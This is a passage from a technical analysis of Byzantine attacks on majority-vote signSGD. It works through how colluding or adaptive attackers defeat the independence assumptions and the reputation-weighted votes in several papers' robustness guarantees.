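Without attackers, the seven honest workers would produce a wrong majority 3.3% of the time. If $A$ of the four attackers vote correctly, the majority is wrong when $Z \le 5 - A$. As long as the attackers' votes don't depend on the honest ones,

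$$\Pr[\text{wrong}] = \sum_{a=0}^{4} \Pr[A = a]\,\Pr[Z \le 5 - a].$$

Attackers that send independent random bits give

$$\tfrac{1}{16}(0.4233) + \tfrac{4}{16}(0.1480) + \tfrac{6}{16}(0.0333) + \tfrac{4}{16}(0.0047) + \tfrac{1}{16}(0.0004) = 0.077.$$

If each attacker inverts its own estimate, it votes correctly 20% of the time, and the sum becomes

$$0.4096(0.4233) + 0.4096(0.1480) + 0.1536(0.0333) + 0.0256(0.0047) + 0.0016(0.0004) = 0.239.$$

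The attackers can also pool their estimates, take a majority and all send the opposite, as in the MNIST experiment by Mengoli and colleagues. If they break ties at random, their majority is right with probability $0.4096 + 0.4096 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1536) = 0.896$. All four then vote wrong together, and otherwise all four vote correctly:

$$0.896(0.4233) + 0.104(0.0004) = 0.379.$$

Finally, attackers who know the true sign always vote against it, which leaves only $\Pr[Z \le 5] = 0.423$.

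| What the attackers do | $q$ | Chance of wrong aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Send independent random bits | 0.5 | 7.7% |
| Each invert their own estimate | 0.8 | 23.9% |
| All invert their pooled majority | 0.896 | 37.9% |
| All vote against the true sign | 1 | 42.3% |

Damage rises with $q$ in these four cases, but $q$ does not fully determine it. Pooling makes the attackers' information more accurate and also makes them vote together. Four independent attackers with $q = 0.896$ would cause a wrong aggregation 31.9% of the time. Pooling raises the rate of wrong aggregation by 14 percentage points, about eight from better information and six from voting together.

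### The same flip probability, different damage

The effect of voting together is easiest to see with random bits. Suppose the four attackers toss one coin and all send the result. Each attacker still sends the wrong sign half the time, so $q$ is still 0.5, but the chance of a wrong aggregation is now

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.4233) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.0004) = 0.212.$$

That is 21.2%, compared with 7.7% for separate coins. These attackers know nothing about the gradient and only need to agree on a random number, which they could do before training starts.

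Attackers who know the true sign and can see the honest votes have a further option. They can vote wrong only when it changes the result, and only as often as necessary:

| Correct honest votes | Wrong votes the attackers send | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or 7 | 0, because they can't win | 0.5767 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.2753 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.1147 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.0287 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.0043 |
| 0 or 1 | 0, because the honest workers are wrong anyway | 0.0004 |

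They win whenever $Z \le 5$, so they do the full 42.3% damage of the always-wrong attack. Their average flip probability is only

$$q = \frac{4(0.2753) + 3(0.1147) + 2(0.0287) + 1(0.0043)}{4} = 0.377.$$

Four independent attackers with the same $q$ would achieve far less:

$$0.0201(0.4233) + 0.1333(0.1480) + 0.3308(0.0333) + 0.3649(0.0047) + 0.1510(0.0004) = 0.041.$$

With the same flip probability, the aggregation can be wrong 4.1% or 42.3% of the time. Attackers who see the honest votes can also raise their $q$ to any value between 0.377 and 1 without changing the damage, by sending extra wrong votes when they can't win. An assurance that $q$ is at most 0.5, for example, would give the server no protection from them.

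They can also appear more accurate than honest workers. If they give up whenever five honest votes are correct, and otherwise behave as before, their $q$ falls to 0.101, about half the honest workers' error rate of 0.2. They still cause a wrong aggregation 14.8% of the time, almost twice as often as attackers who flip their votes independently.

### Where independence enters the proof

Theorem 4 of Jin and colleagues assumes that the number of wrong votes, counting honest workers and attackers together, is a Poisson binomial variable, which is the number of successes in independent trials whose probabilities may differ. Without this assumption, the proof could not replace the average of $e^{aW}$, where $W$ is the lead of wrong votes over correct ones, with a product of one factor per worker.

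The supplement to the 2020 preprint shows this step in full, but only honest workers cast random votes there. The step fails for attackers who share information. For four random bits and $a = 0.5$, the product is 1.62. If the attackers all send the same bit, the true average is 3.76, so the product no longer bounds the chance of a wrong majority.

Dependence between attackers changes the spread of the number of wrong votes but not the average. $B$ independent attackers send $Bq$ wrong votes on average, with a variance of $Bq(1-q)$. If they all send the same vote, the average is still $Bq$ but the variance is $B^2q(1-q)$. For four attackers sending random bits ($q = 1/2$), the variance rises from 1 to 4.

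This gap widens as the number of workers grows. With ten times as many workers as in the example (70 honest and 40 attackers), the chance of a wrong aggregation falls from 23.9% to about 2% if each attacker inverts its own estimate, because independent errors largely cancel. If the attackers share a single coin, the chance stays at about 21%.

In larger systems, dependence can make the theorem's conclusion false. Suppose there are 100 honest workers with $p = 0.8$ and 100 attackers with $q = 0.6$. If all votes were independent, the theorem's method would bound the chance of a wrong majority at 0.7%. Now suppose the attackers all hold a copy of the same small dataset, which gives the right sign 60% of the time, and they send the opposite of the sign it gives. Their $q$ is still 0.6, but whenever the dataset gives the right sign, all 100 attackers vote wrong together and the honest workers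 can't outvote them. The majority therefore moves the parameter the wrong way 60% of the time.

These attackers don't know the true sign, see no honest votes and exchange no messages during training, so they are not omniscient. A guarantee for $q = 0.6$ can therefore fail against attackers much weaker than the ones Mengoli and colleagues have in mind.

### Why the result at $q = 1$ survives

The problem disappears at $q = 1$, because an attacker that always votes wrong contributes a constant, which is independent of everything else. Since no other strategy makes a wrong majority more likely, the guarantee at $q = 1$ covers every strategy on that coordinate, including those in which attackers collude.

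The proofs by Sohn and colleagues, by Mengoli and colleagues, and in the 2020 preprint all use the same fact and treat only the honest votes as random. The preprint adds the attackers as a fixed number of wrong votes. It doesn't need a flip probability for them, so the charge of inconsistency wouldn't apply to it.

Mengoli and colleagues acknowledge that both sides reach the same limit on the number of attackers, $B < (2p-1)M$. Their comparison assumes every honest worker is equally accurate, supposedly without loss of generality. Jin and colleagues need only the average accuracy, which helps when workers hold different data.

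The constant $c$ that Jin and colleagues use is easy to calculate, although Mengoli and colleagues also say that the two probability bounds are hard to compare because Jin and colleagues give no formula for it. Corollary 2, the special case of Theorem 4 for $q = 1$, requires an explicit expression to be at most $(1-c)/2$ for some positive $c$, so the largest possible $c$ is one minus twice that expression. With 100 honest workers, 50 attackers and $p = 0.8$, the expression is 0.478 and the largest $c$ is 0.044.

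The expression is a bound on the chance of a wrong aggregation, so the two papers can be compared directly. The table uses the version of Mengoli and colleagues' vote bound that is stated in terms of accuracy, before they replace accuracy with the signal-to-noise ratio.

| Honest workers and attackers | Actual chance, $q = 1$ | Bound from Mengoli and colleagues | Bound from Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
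| 100 and 50 | 13% | 40% | 48% |
| 1,000 and 500 | below 0.01% | 13% | 0.06% |

The bound from Mengoli and colleagues is slightly better for 150 workers and much worse for 1,500. It shrinks like $1/\sqrt{Q}$, while the other shrinks exponentially when the proportions stay fixed.

### Attackers who change after the server has profiled them

Even for independent attackers, a higher $q$ means more damage only if the server counts all votes equally. Park and Lee's server reverses the votes of workers who have usually been wrong, so an attacker that changes its behaviour can mislead the server.

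Suppose the four attackers in the eleven-worker example invert their own estimates while the server is learning. Once the server has learned every worker's error rate correctly, it reverses the attackers' votes, which makes them useful, and the weighted majority is wrong only 1.2% of the time. If the attackers then start voting like honest workers, their $q$ drops from 0.8 to 0.2, but the server still reverses their votes, so the chance of a wrong aggregation rises to 23.9%. If they instead know the true signs and always send them, $q$ is 0 and the chance is 42.3%. Until the server's weights adjust, a worker that always sends the correct sign does as much damage as one that always sends the wrong sign does under an ordinary majority vote.

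The 2020 preprint contains a simpler weighted vote, which attackers can exploit in the opposite direction. Each worker starts with a credit of 1. After every round, the server adds to this credit the share of coordinates on which the worker agreed with the result and subtracts the share on which it disagreed. The worker's weight in the next vote is its credit, or zero if the credit is negative.

Jin and colleagues tested the weighted vote against attackers who flipped signs from the beginning. On CIFAR-10, five attackers made training diverge under the unweighted vote, but with weights the accuracy was almost the same as without attackers. The weighted vote also did better against ten attackers than the unweighted vote did against one.

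Patient attackers would be more dangerous. Suppose the four attackers know the true signs and vote correctly for 100 rounds. They agree with nearly every result and build up a credit of about 101 each. The honest workers agree on 80% of coordinates, so they gain 0.6 per round and reach about 61 each. The attackers then start voting wrong on every coordinate. Their combined weight is 404 and the honest workers' is 427, so the server gets a coordinate right only if all seven honest workers do. The result is wrong 79.0% of the time, nearly twice as often as under an ordinary vote.

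The credits then make things worse, because the server compares votes with its own results, not the true signs. The attackers now agree with the result on 79% of coordinates and gain credit, while the honest workers agree on only 41% and lose it. After another seven rounds, the attackers outweigh even a unanimous honest group.

Attackers who can see the honest votes don't even need a period of good behaviour. Suppose every coordinate has $p = 0.8$ and the server of Park and Lee starts with equal weights. The attackers may either vote wrong every time or use the strategy with $q = 0.377$, sharing the wrong votes evenly among themselves. In both cases 42.3% of the first round's results are wrong, and they are the same results. But the server's records of the attackers differ sharply:

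| Worker | Disagrees with the server's result | Weight in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| Honest worker | 32.8% | 0.72 |
| Attacker with $q = 1$ | 57.7% | −0.31 |
| Attacker with $q = 0.377$ | 4.7% | 3.02 |

The server starts reversing the votes of the always-wrong attackers. It gives the other attackers more than four times the weight of an honest worker, so any two of them can outvote all seven honest workers. Seeing the honest votes lets the attackers take over this vote after one round, although it didn't help them do more damage against an ordinary vote. Park and Lee, who assume that attackers can't see the honest workers' data, don't claim to handle this case.

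### What Jin and colleagues could reply

Jin and colleagues could answer that their scale includes the worst case. Corollary 2 covers what they call the most powerful attackers, and a designer who relies on it doesn't have to predict anyone's behaviour. Smaller values of $q$ remain useful for machines that fail independently, such as workers with separate broken memory chips, and Theorem 4 is correct for those machines.

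They could add that in their own tests, attackers who all sent the same random signs did less damage than attackers who reversed their signs. The eleven-worker example gives the same order, with 21.2% when attackers share a coin and 23.9% when they invert their estimates. But with 110 workers in the same proportions, the order reverses, with about 21% for the shared coin and 2% for inverted estimates, so a test with few workers isn't enough to determine how dangerous coordination is.

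Their Theorem 6, on the error-feedback variant, gives a better reply. The server carries over what each update leaves out, so the parameters follow the sum of all the votes over time instead of a series of majorities. The average of that sum doesn't depend on whether the votes are independent.

The 100 attackers who share one small dataset are all wrong on 60% of votes, and the wrong signs then lead by 40 on average. On the other 40% they are all correct, and the correct signs lead by 160. A majority vote ignores the size of these leads and is wrong more often than right. The sum keeps the sizes, so the correct sign gains $0.4 \times 160 - 0.6 \times 40 = 40$ votes per round on average. For the sum, the average flip probability therefore seems enough to determine whether training moves in the right direction, even if the attackers coordinate. But that probability must hold in every round,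 whatever has happened before, and a designer still can't know it in advance unless it is 1.

Mengoli and colleagues are therefore right that the majority-vote guarantees for $q$ below 1 don't cover Byzantine attackers. The reason is that the guarantees treat the attackers' votes as independent, not that they use a probability. Mengoli and colleagues' own attackers on MNIST also have a flip probability, which is below 1 because those attackers only estimate the true signs. Jin and colleagues don't state the independence assumption in their threat model. They introduce it only when they call the number of wrong votes a Poisson binomial variable.
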